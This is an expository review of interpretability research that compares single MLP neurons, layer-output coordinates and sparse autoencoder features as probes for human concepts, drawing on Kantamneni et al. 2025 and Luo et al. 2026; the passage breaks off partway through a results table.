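# Do individual MLP neurons in language models already separate human concepts? Neurons, sparse autoencoder features and layer outputs compared

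## Neurons, layer outputs and SAE features, and how a concept is looked for in them

To predict the next word, a large language model computes a long series of vectors, or lists of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. This would be easiest if each number tracked one concept, so that one rose when the text was in French and another when it mentioned baseball, but most researchers in the field now believe that a single number usually mixes several concepts. To separate these concepts, they train a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose units should each represent one concept. In 2025 and 2026, several groups compared SAE units with the raw numbers inside the model, and in some of these comparisons the raw numbers did as well or better.

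The word "neuron" has at least two meanings in this literature, which refer to different points in the model's computation. Much of what a group finds depends on which raw values it took.

### One token through one layer

A model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, 4,096 numbers long in the Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. The running total has the name residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step as

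r_new = r_old + a + m

where a is the attention output, m is the MLP output, and r_new is the *layer output*. One entry of that last vector is a *layer-output coordinate*.

The MLP neurons sit inside the computation of m. Let x be the vector that enters the MLP (the residual stream after attention, rescaled to a standard size). In Llama-type models each neuron has two weight vectors, wᵢ and uᵢ, and its activation is

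hᵢ(x) = SiLU(wᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

SiLU is close to zero for very negative z and close to z itself for large positive z, so the first factor works as a gate on the second. If wᵢ·x = 4 and uᵢ·x = 2, the neuron's activation is about 7.9. If wᵢ·x drops to −4, the gate is nearly shut and the activation is about −0.14. Older models such as GPT-2 have a single weight vector per neuron and no separate gate. Their layers have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, as *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) describes for GPT-2.

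A second matrix, the down-projection, turns the neuron activations into the MLP output. Each neuron has one column vᵢ of this matrix, as long as the residual stream, and

m = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + h₃v₃ + …

From here on, an *MLP neuron* is one hᵢ, a value after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Each entry of m, and so of the layer output, is a sum to which all the neurons in the layer may contribute, which makes it a poor substitute for a single neuron. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work had nevertheless used MLP outputs as the "neuron" baseline against which SAE features looked good.

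A gated neuron's activation can also be strongly negative (with uᵢ·x = −2 in the example above, it would be about −7.9). When wᵢ·x is large and positive, hᵢ is roughly the product (wᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x), which equals ¼[((wᵢ+uᵢ)·x)² − ((wᵢ−uᵢ)·x)²]. Large positive values therefore come from inputs that line up with wᵢ+uᵢ, and large negative ones from inputs that line up with wᵢ−uᵢ. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, use a similar approximation, find that the two directions are nearly perpendicular, and count each neuron as two features, one per sign.

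### Why the neuron axes are special and the layer-output axes mostly are not

A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space, and many different sets of axes can describe that point. So before interpreting a single coordinate, we need a reason to choose its axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set of axes a *privileged basis* if something in the architecture singles it out.

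The layer output has no obvious preferred set of coordinates. Every block takes its input from the residual stream through a matrix and adds its result back through another matrix. One could therefore rotate everything added to the residual stream, apply the reverse rotation inside every matrix that takes input from it, and obtain a model with exactly the same behaviour but entirely different coordinates. (The rescaling step before each block complicates this slightly.) The same argument applies to the MLP output.

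The same trick fails for neurons, because a later matrix cannot in general absorb a rotation applied before the nonlinearity. ReLU, a simpler nonlinearity, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With two neurons, it turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Without a nonlinearity, the MLP's two matrices would collapse into one and the values between them could be written in any coordinates, so individual neurons would have no special status.

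A privileged basis makes training more likely to align concepts with the axes, but does not guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues call such a basis a minimal condition for it to make sense to ask what a neuron means.

The axes of the layer output are slightly less arbitrary than the theory predicts. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. They also measured the kurtosis of the activation vectors, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are and should be 3 if the axes are arbitrary. It was far above 3, and fell to almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation. They ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and showed that rounding errors were an unlikely one. They therefore suspected the training algorithm,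 Adam, which treats the coordinates individually because it scales the update of each weight separately. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this suspicion, since its small language models did not show the effect when trained with plain gradient descent.

Extreme values need not carry any meaning. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested for meaning more directly in 12 models. For each of several linguistic properties, such as correct verb agreement or how pleasant a word is, they found the layer-output coordinate that correlated best with it, before and after rotating the axes at random. The best correlation was higher on the original axes by 0.018 to 0.054, depending on the property. A rotation optimised for the purpose beat the original axes by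 much more, so the preference for the native coordinates is real but small. A theoretical paper, *Contravariance Theory* (2026), predicts privileged axes in the MLP and attention branches and none in the residual stream, which is roughly right.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

The standard explanation for why neurons don't take one concept each, even if they have a privileged basis, is that there are too many concepts. In *superposition*, a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest interesting case, three concepts in two dimensions. We can call the concepts French, baseball and chemistry, and place their directions at 120 degrees to one another.

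| Concepts present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| baseball | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| chemistry | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| French and baseball | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| all three | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 goes up for baseball and down for chemistry, while Unit 1 responds to all three concepts. Units that respond to several unrelated concepts are called *polysemantic*. The concepts can still be recovered by projecting the pair of values onto each of the three concept directions and setting negative results to zero. A text with only baseball in it gives projections of −0.5, 1 and −0.5 for French, baseball and chemistry, which become the correct values of 0, 1 and 0. A text with both French and baseball gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right concepts but at half strength. If all three concepts are present, they cancel out, and no method could tell that text from one with none of them.

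Storing more concepts than there are dimensions works well only if the concepts seldom occur together, and most concepts in text are rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested this by giving a small artificial network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Whether trained language models make heavy use of that room in their neurons has to be tested on the language models themselves.

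### What a sparse autoencoder does

The recovery procedure in the example (project onto three directions, cut off the negatives) had one convenience that real models lack: the directions were known. An SAE has to learn them from activations alone, without labels. Given an activation vector x, its encoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c),

a vector with many more entries than x, often tens of thousands. Each entry of f is an *SAE feature*. Its decoder then rebuilds the input as a weighted sum of learned directions g₁, g₂ and so on:

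x̂ = b + f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on feature activity, which pushes most features to zero on any given input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, presents this as the classical problem of sparse dictionary learning. The three-concept example shows how the penalty is meant to help an SAE find the concepts. If the SAE describes a baseball text along the original two axes, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 (times λ). With a learned direction for baseball, it is 1 (times λ). As long as concepts mostly occur one at a time, a dictionary with a direction for each concept has the lowest penalty.

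The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate feature strengths. For a single active feature of true strength 1, the loss is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations on each token.

Neither term of the SAE loss refers to human concepts. The method relies on the assumption that the sparse description of a model's activations with the lowest loss will be in terms people recognise. Comparing SAE features with raw units is one way to test this assumption.

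Researchers can attach an SAE to any of the vectors in a layer. The SAEs in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) take the layer output, which contains the accumulated results of all earlier layers, whereas an MLP neuron holds one value computed in one MLP. A *transcoder* has the same sparse hidden layer as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP output m from the MLP input x, so it imitates the MLP's computation instead of rebuilding a vector. Here, "encoder" means any map from activations to units that someone intends to read one by one.

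### Probes and the AUC

To find where in a model the distinction between French and other text shows up, researchers usually take texts labelled as French or not and train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the label from activations. Most probes here are logistic regressions, which convert a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. A *dense probe* can use every unit in the activation vector, a *sparse probe* only k of them, and a *1-D probe* just one. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied sparse probes to MLP neurons. A common shortcut for choosing the units in a sparse or 1-D probe is to rank them by the difference between their average values on positive and negative examples.

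Several of the comparisons score probes by the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a random positive example receives a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. For example, if a unit takes the values 3.1, 0.9 and 0.4 on three French sentences and 1.2, 0.1 and −0.2 on three English ones, 3.1 is higher than all three English values, and 0.9 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The French value is therefore higher in seven of the nine French–English pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

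AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a logistic regression on a single unit cannot improve on the unit's own ranking. It can only reverse the ranking, which helps if the unit's activation falls when the concept is present. This is why some papers report the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. For the same reason, a gated neuron with French at both ends of its range and English in the middle would score about 0.5, however informative it is, unless one first separates its positive and negative values.

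Among thousands of units, some will separate a concept well by chance. With only three French and three English sentences, a unit with random values has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all the French sentences above all the English ones, so about 500 of 10,000 such units would reach a perfect AUC. Luo and colleagues therefore pick the unit on one part of the data and report its AUC on another.

An example with two units shows most easily how far a dense probe and a 1-D probe can diverge. Each text has a formality level of −4, 0 or 4. Unit 1 outputs the formality level, plus 1 if the text is French, and Unit 2 outputs the negative of the formality level, plus 1 if the text is French.

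| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, casual | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| English, neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| English, formal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| French, casual | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| French, neutral | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| French, formal | 5 | −3 | 2 |

A dense probe adds the two units and separates the languages perfectly, with an AUC of 1. Either unit alone ranks six of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.67. The single-unit AUC falls as the number of formality levels grows. With n evenly spaced levels it is (n + 1)/2n, which is 0.55 for ten levels and 0.505 for a hundred, while the dense probe stays at 1. A high dense score therefore shows that the information is present. Only the 1-D score, or the score of a probe with very few units, is evidence about whether the model or an encoder has *disentangled* the concept, meaning that one unit or very few carry it.

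There is no superposition in this table, since French lies along (1, 1) and formality along (1, −1), and these two directions are perpendicular. The units are polysemantic only because the axes are at 45 degrees to the concepts, a case that Shi and colleagues distinguish from real overlap. A single unit can therefore score poorly because of either superposition or rotation. Rotation is likely in the layer output, where almost nothing aligns concepts with the axes. The nonlinearity in the MLP discourages rotation, which is a reason to expect its neurons to score better than the layer output in a 1-D probe, even if both vectors carry the same information.

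### Three questions that are easy to merge

A claim that neurons or SAE features are "interpretable" can be about any of three questions, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others.

To find out whether some unit tracks a given concept, a researcher searches all the units for the best match. A 1-D probe is the natural test. One good unit among thousands is enough for a high score, and the score doesn't measure how well the others match.

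To test whether a typical unit means one thing, a researcher picks a unit, ideally at random, and looks at the texts on which it is most active. To do this at scale, researchers have a language model describe each unit from such texts. The *automated interpretability score* measures how well that description predicts when the unit fires on new texts.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a sharp disagreement between probing scores and the text on which a unit is most active. They probed for 1,500 bigrams (specific two-word phrases) with single MLP neurons, keeping only the most active neurons on each token, and with single transcoder features. The neurons reached a near-perfect mean AUC of 0.988. But when they checked where each selected unit was most active, it was on the bigram itself for 75.6 per cent of the bigrams with transcoder features and close to 0 per cent with neurons. A neuron can be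 more active on texts with the phrase than on the comparison texts, and still be far more active on something else that the probing data did not include.

A single concept can also be split across several features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first SAE papers, describes a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes, so it has more or less one meaning. But it does not fire on all apostrophes. Another feature covers those in words like "we'll", and a third covers those in words like "don't". A 1-D probe for "this token is an apostrophe" would score lower on each of the three features because each misses apostrophes that the other two cover.

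Testing whether the model uses a unit requires an intervention, because probes and descriptions rely only on observation. Arora and colleagues replace the activations of chosen units with their average over a dataset and measure how the model's preference between two possible next words changes. A neuron affects later layers through its column vᵢ of the down-projection. If its activation hᵢ perfectly tracks whether the text is French but later computations barely depend on the direction vᵢ, the neuron is an excellent detector of French with almost no influence on what the model writes. A polysemantic neuron can be essential to a prediction even though it responds to several unrelated concepts.

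## Kantamneni et al. 2025: SAE probes against ordinary probes on 113 tasks

If SAE features stand for concepts, a probe built from them should have an advantage over one built from raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found no consistent advantage. Both kinds of probe used the output of layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Ordinary probes could use all of that vector's coordinates, while SAE probes could use at most 128 SAE features computed from it.

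Kantamneni et al. chose probing because nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so there is no correct list to check SAE features against. Researchers had mostly graded SAEs on how accurately they rebuild activations. Detecting a concept from labelled examples, by contrast, is a task people want done, and the score is hard to fake.

### Two kinds of probe on one vector

Each task is a set of texts, each with a yes-or-no label. Some labels are straightforward, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Others require judgement, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts are 5 to 1,024 tokens long. The probes receive only the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text.

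The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Gemma's activations, and have about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million features. To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues ranked the features by the difference in average value between positive and negative training texts, kept the top k (16 or 128) and fitted a logistic regression to them. This ranking favours features with large values. A feature that is 1 on every positive text and 0 on every negative one separates the classes perfectly, but it ranks below a feature that averages 20 on positive texts and 15 on negative ones, even if that feature's values overlap heavily between the classes. This does less harm when the probe uses 128 features than when it uses only one.

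In trial runs, the AUC rose with k, the number of SAE features the probe used, on almost every dataset, usually fairly smoothly. Most of these labels were probably spread over many features, since adding features would not help if one carried the whole label. SAEs with more active features per token also gave better probes, while dictionary size made little difference. The team chose these settings using test scores, a small leak that they acknowledge and that, if anything, inflates the SAE results.

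On the raw side, there were five baselines:

- logistic regression on all coordinates
- logistic regression on the main directions of variation in the data (PCA regression)
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text like the training texts with the most similar activations
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

The last of these is a multilayer perceptron that the researchers trained as a classifier, and it is separate from the MLP neurons inside Gemma. Logistic regression was the best of the five methods more often than any other.

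### The quiver of arrows

With several SAEs, two values of k and five baselines, some method will look good on any given task by luck. To control for this, Kantamneni and colleagues ask how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. They call the available methods a quiver of arrows, and the test goes like this for each task:

1. Train every baseline and measure its AUC on validation data, which the training did not use.
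2. Choose the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on a separate test set.
3. Add the SAE probes to the quiver and choose again, still by validation AUC.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

The result can be negative. Take these invented numbers:

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.86 | 0.87 |
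| SAE probe | 0.91 | 0.87 |

If the practitioner would otherwise pick logistic regression and get an AUC of 0.89, adding the SAE probe to the options leads them to pick it instead and get 0.87, which is 0.02 lower. Mistakes like this are easy to make because the validation sets are small. With 1,024 labelled texts, the team set aside a fifth for validation, about 205 texts, and an AUC of 0.9 measured on so few has a standard error of roughly 0.02.

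If the team had chosen methods by test AUC instead, adding methods could never have lowered the score, and SAE probes would have seemed useful even if they were noise. This nearly misled the team. *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper by its two lead authors, describes their initial excitement about apparent wins on very noisy datasets. The wins disappeared once they chose methods by validation AUC.

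The quiver puts SAE probes at a slight disadvantage, because each additional probe is another chance to pick one that has overfitted. But this cannot explain the negative result, because SAE probes also scored lower on average in direct comparisons.

### No gain in any setting

The standard setting had balanced classes and up to 1,024 training texts. An SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, because an SAE loses some of the information in the vector it encodes, and a dense probe with plenty of data can find the right direction on its own. They therefore made the tasks harder in ways that should favour a small set of meaningful features.

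They first reduced the training data from 1,024 texts to 2 in 20 steps. The quiver then often selected SAE probes, but this is not evidence in their favour, because most methods reach a perfect validation score with very few texts and the team broke ties in favour of the SAE. Next, they varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. Access to SAE probes did not raise the average test AUC in either case.

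For the third test, Kantamneni et al. flipped up to half of the training labels at random. The validation labels were then wrong as well and couldn't be used to choose a method, so they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe (16,000 features, k = 128). The SAE probe had no meaningful advantage at any noise level.

The fourth test changed the texts between training and testing (covariate shift). For eight tasks, the team trained probes on the usual texts and tested them on 300 altered ones. They changed the language in some tasks, replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others, and used harder versions of existing benchmarks in two. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on the altered texts.

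The first three tests and the standard setting gave similar results on Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 16 and with a different family of SAEs, except that SAE probes did clearly better on a few tasks. The team didn't repeat the covariate-shift test on Llama. They also tried eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

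### What the best single features detected

The team also ran 1-D probes. For each task, they picked the best single SAE feature and had a language model describe it.

| Task | Test AUC | Description of the best SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "living room" | 0.999 | rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
| Place in Italy | 0.989 | names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | basketball teams, players and terms |
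| Headline from the Obama years | 0.782 | strings of numbers |
| Topic of a news article | 0.990 | mathematical or programming notation |

The features for living rooms and basketball look like the kind of features SAEs are meant to find. In the Italian case, Kantamneni and colleagues think the feature is about Italy and the description is wrong. The last row is more worrying, because the same feature came out best on three tasks about news topics, with AUCs of 0.988 to 0.991, and Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that it separates the classes by text length. On such a task, a neuron or an SAE feature can reach an AUC of nearly 1 without any connection to the topic.

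The "living room" feature passed every check in English, but its AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 when the team introduced covariate shift by translating the test sentences into French. They considered whether the eight-feature SAE probe had relied on irrelevant features that happened to fit the training data, or whether the relevant feature was itself too narrow.

To test the first, they had OpenAI's o1 model rank the eight features by the relevance of their descriptions, and dropped the less relevant ones. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUC on the translated sentences by 0.024, a small part of the drop caused by translation. The same step raised the AUC by 0.052 on another task and did not help on a third. The ranking was also imperfect, as the feature o1 ranked last, described as being about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences (0.648).

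The second explanation held up better. The team translated "living room" into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English phrase and not active at all on the French one. So the feature detects the English phrase almost perfectly. Whether that counts as carrying a human concept depends on whether the concept is the phrase or the room itself, and English training sentences cannot separate the two. A dense probe trained on the same sentences has the same ambiguity, but it can also use anything else in the layer output that English and French share.

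### Mislabelled sentences

The most promising result for SAEs came from a dataset with bad labels. CoLA is a standard collection of English sentences that linguists have marked as acceptable or not. One feature of the largest SAE seemed to respond to ungrammatical text and classified the sentences with an AUC of 0.76. Kantamneni and colleagues looked at sentences that activated this feature but were labeled grammatical, and many seemed plainly ungrammatical, such as "He will can go".

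Kantamneni et al. then had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences and took the majority vote as the corrected label. The corrected label differed from the original on 25 per cent of the sentences. Against the corrected labels, the single feature, a 128-feature SAE probe, logistic regression and the original CoLA labels were about equally accurate. But on the sentences where the two labels differed, the single feature did best, followed by the SAE probe, with logistic regression well behind.

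This result is less impressive than it sounds, because if the feature is better on the disputed quarter but no more accurate overall, it must be worse on the other three quarters. A probe trained on wrong labels learns some of the errors. A probe on a single feature can adjust only a scale and an offset, so it can't fit many of them, but this also limits what it can learn from correct labels.

The corrected labels are also doubtful. The feature and the majority vote both rejected, for example, "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is a little old-fashioned but correct English. When human speakers judged CoLA sentences in an earlier study, they disagreed with the labels in only 13 per cent of cases. The feature may therefore be partly detecting unusual phrasing, and language models may share that bias.

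Logistic regression could find mislabelled sentences too. The ones it most confidently called ungrammatical, against their labels, were mostly ungrammatical, and both lists contained "An example of these substances be tobacco". On a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, an SAE feature with an AUC of 0.82 was active mainly on punctuation, which led the team to discover that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later ran the logistic regression probe over more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text, and it was also most active on punctuation.

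Kantamneni and Engels nevertheless think that inspecting data is the best current case for SAEs. Public websites already offer descriptions and example texts for every feature of many SAEs, which makes inspection much faster. A list of features can also reveal a flaw that is only the second or third strongest signal in a dataset, whereas a dense probe combines all the signals into one direction.

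### How a weak baseline produced a win

In 2024, a group at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting dangerous biology questions. They took each SAE feature's highest value across all the tokens in a text, a step known as max-pooling, and trained a classifier on these maxima. This can help a lot, because a feature that is active on one telling word in the middle of a text may be inactive at the end.

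Kantamneni et al. 2025 also max-pooled the raw coordinates, which made the comparison unfair. Max-pooling makes sense only for units that each mean something on their own. The axes of the layer output are mostly arbitrary, so a coordinate's highest value in a text could come from any of many concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline that can search the whole text without relying on the axes. If xₜ is the layer output at token t, their attention-pooled probe computes

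score = a₁(v·x₁) + a₂(v·x₂) + …, with aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / (exp(q·x₁) + exp(q·x₂) + …).

Training adjusts the two vectors q and v. The second is an ordinary probe direction, and the first determines how much each token counts.

When all probes used only the last token, the SAE probe beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of the datasets. With max-pooling for the SAE probe and a baseline that still used only the last token, this rose to 19.6 per cent. Once both sides could choose between the last token and pooling, with attention pooling available for the raw activations, it fell to 8.7 per cent. Three of the tasks show how much the best method varies:

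| Task | Raw, last token | SAE, best pooled version | Raw, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Two sentences are logically neutral | 0.856 | 0.742 | 0.844 |

Most of the benefit in finding places in Manhattan came from looking at more than one token, though the first two columns alone would suggest that it came from SAE features. The percentages correspond to only 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets in the paper's results table (60 in the text). On many of these datasets, several methods score 0.99 or more, so a win may depend on the third decimal place.

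The study also doesn't include MLP neurons as a baseline, although max-pooling them would make sense because they have a privileged basis. Its raw probes always combine the coordinates of the layer output, and it never compares its best single SAE features with single neurons. It shows that a dense probe on the layer output is hard to beat, but not whether a single MLP neuron separates concepts better or worse than a single SAE feature. Luo and colleagues later reused the 113 tasks to compare units one at a time.

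### Harmful requests, unanswerable questions and GPT-4o

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied one task in depth, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They also used the output of layer 20 in the conversation-trained version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training data mixed harmful and harmless requests, some wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse). The shifted test set had different requests, new jailbreaks, and requests that look harmful but aren't, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful text in capitals.

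A dense probe reached an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted test set. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap to the dense probe. SAE probes with around 20 features fit the training data and did well on new requests of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse than the dense probe on the shifted set. The team had expected them to do better there, because a probe using a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

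The SAE had lost some of the necessary information. When Smith and colleagues trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂, it scored 0.002 lower than a probe trained on the original vector on ordinary test data, and 0.048 lower on the shifted set. This loss can't fully explain the single-feature result, which was already poor on the training data. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a single concept, or the SAE may have failed to isolate it.

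Like Kantamneni and colleagues, the team found SAE features useful for cleaning data. One of the features that best separated their harmful from their harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which the SAE lost. Because of their own results and similar ones elsewhere, they decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though they do not consider SAEs useless.

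Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested a more abstract concept, whether a question can be answered from the information given, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* They used one dataset of passages and questions to select single SAE features of Gemma 2's layer output. At layer 31, the best features were right about 80 per cent of the time on that dataset, and a dense probe about 90 per cent. On other datasets, the accuracy of both varied widely. A few of the SAE features did fairly well on questions about whether a named person is a known celebrity, where the dense probe did badly, but those features did poorly on yes-or-no questions.

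The team also found good features for several of the other datasets at layer 20, but the search on the first dataset had not selected them. Answerability thus seems to be split across features by context, much like apostrophes in the early SAE work. Dense probes can fail in the same way, so the problem isn't peculiar to SAEs.

Tillman and Mossing's OpenAI study, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025), was more favourable to SAEs. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on the layer output of GPT-4o. Max-pooled probes on its features detected harassment, violence and false answers better than a probe on the raw activations of the last token. With enough training data, ten features were nearly enough to detect harassment. On the sentiment of film reviews, max-pooled SAE probes did worse than last-token probes when there were few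 labels, presumably because the model gathers sentiment at the end of the text and the other tokens mostly add noise.

Tillman and Mossing report no attention-pooled baseline, so these wins have the weakness that Kantamneni and colleagues had identified. Max-pooling the raw coordinates made the raw probes worse, as one would expect. In two of four tests on a new type of text, SAE probes also generalised worse than last-token raw probes with the same score on familiar text. Tillman and Mossing also tried adding a question to the end of the text, such as whether it contained violence, and probing the last token. This method used no SAE, was at least as good, and needed fewer labels. The question probably causes the model to collect the relevant information from earlier tokens, which is roughly what pooling does outside the model.

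### Is probing the right test?

A commenter on *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that even an SAE that recovered every feature of a model exactly, with no reconstruction error, might not beat a dense probe, because the probe learns from labels. Such an SAE would still be extremely valuable for working out how the model computes its answers. Kantamneni and Engels's team replied that the results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering unknown features, but that they had hoped for more from SAEs.

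The same commenter thought it unfair to use one layer for all tasks. If a concept has its own feature at layer 12 but not at layer 20, a sparse probe does much worse at layer 20, while a dense probe can still combine many weak signals. The person who replied agreed in principle but doubted that it would make much difference, and nobody in the exchange had tested it.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had worked on applications of SAEs, told the DeepMind team that their experiment really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. He argued that if they don't, this counts against the usefulness of interpretability in general for such tasks, and he had seen no strong reason to expect a benefit there. A member of the team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a slightly lower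 score would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests the SAE did not find the right concepts.

Another reader of the DeepMind post suggested that the SAE might have found a concept close to harmful intent but not identical to it, which the reader called "schmarmful intent". If this is the concept the model uses, researchers should want to know about it, even though a probe for the human version will always predict human labels better. The reader proposed testing predictions of what the model will do instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

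Using that objection to defend SAEs as a description of the model's own concepts means giving up the claim that their features match human concepts. Labelled data are the right standard for the narrower question of whether single units separate human concepts. By that standard, the lack of any single feature that fitted the harmful-intent labels counts against the SAE. It would count equally against neurons if no single neuron fitted them.

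Marks described a test he would consider fair, in which a person reads the feature descriptions and excludes those that should not influence the classifier. His group had used this method to remove the influence of gender from a classifier of people's biographies without any gender labels, although simply deleting gendered words from the texts later turned out to work well too. The pruning of the "living room" probe was a small version of this test, with o1 in place of the person. It improved results on two of three tasks, but the gains were far smaller than the losses caused by translation into French.

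## Luo et al. 2026: one unit at a time, neurons beat SAE features

When Luo and colleagues compared units one at a time on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni et al. 2025, MLP neurons did better than SAE features. In Llama 8B, the best neuron for each task averaged an AUC of 0.82, and the best SAE feature averaged 0.76. The study included neurons only as a baseline for a new kind of encoder, whose single units averaged 0.87.

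### How the best unit was found

The comparison covers two Llama models, with roughly 1 and 8 billion parameters, and one layer in the middle of each. Luo and colleagues took four kinds of units at the last token of each text: the layer's MLP neurons, the coordinates of its output, the features of an SAE, and the units of a diffusion model. The SAE and the diffusion model both take the layer output as their input. The procedure for each task and each kind of unit had four steps:

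1. On the training texts, compute the difference between each unit's average on positive texts and its average on negative ones. Keep the 512 units with the largest differences.
2. Fit a 1-D probe, here a logistic regression, to each of the 512.
3. Choose the unit whose probe has the highest AUC on validation texts.
4. Measure the AUC of that probe on test texts.

The ranking favours units with large values, but this does limited harm here because a unit with small values that separates the classes cleanly can still be the best single unit if it is among the 512.

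### The diffusion model

Diffusion models are best known from image generators, which turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Luo and colleagues trained one on a billion layer outputs instead of pictures. Each training step takes a real layer output x, draws a vector of random noise ε and a number t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two vectors:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

The network receives z and t and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the real vector to the noise. To do this well, it has to learn which activation vectors the language model tends to produce. Training uses no labels and, unlike SAE training, no sparsity penalty.

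The diffusion model is a stack of gated MLP blocks, 24 for Llama 1B and 6 for Llama 8B. Luo et al. call its units meta-neurons, and they follow the same formula as Llama's own MLP neurons. To probe them, Luo et al. mixed a little noise into a layer output (t = 0.1), ran the diffusion model once and recorded the units in all blocks. The diffusion model for Llama 1B has 3.3 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Llama 1B, while the SAE has 0.1 billion.

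### Equal information, unequal units

Luo and colleagues also trained a dense probe on each kind of unit.

| Model | Units | Number of units | AUC of best single unit (95% interval) | AUC of dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | SAE features | 131,072 | 0.76 (0.73–0.79) | 0.90 |
| Llama 8B | Layer-output coordinates | 4,096 | 0.77 (0.74–0.79) | 0.94 |
| Llama 8B | MLP neurons | 14,336 | 0.82 (0.80–0.85) | 0.94 |
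| Llama 8B | Diffusion-model units | 98,304 | 0.87 (0.84–0.89) | 0.94 |
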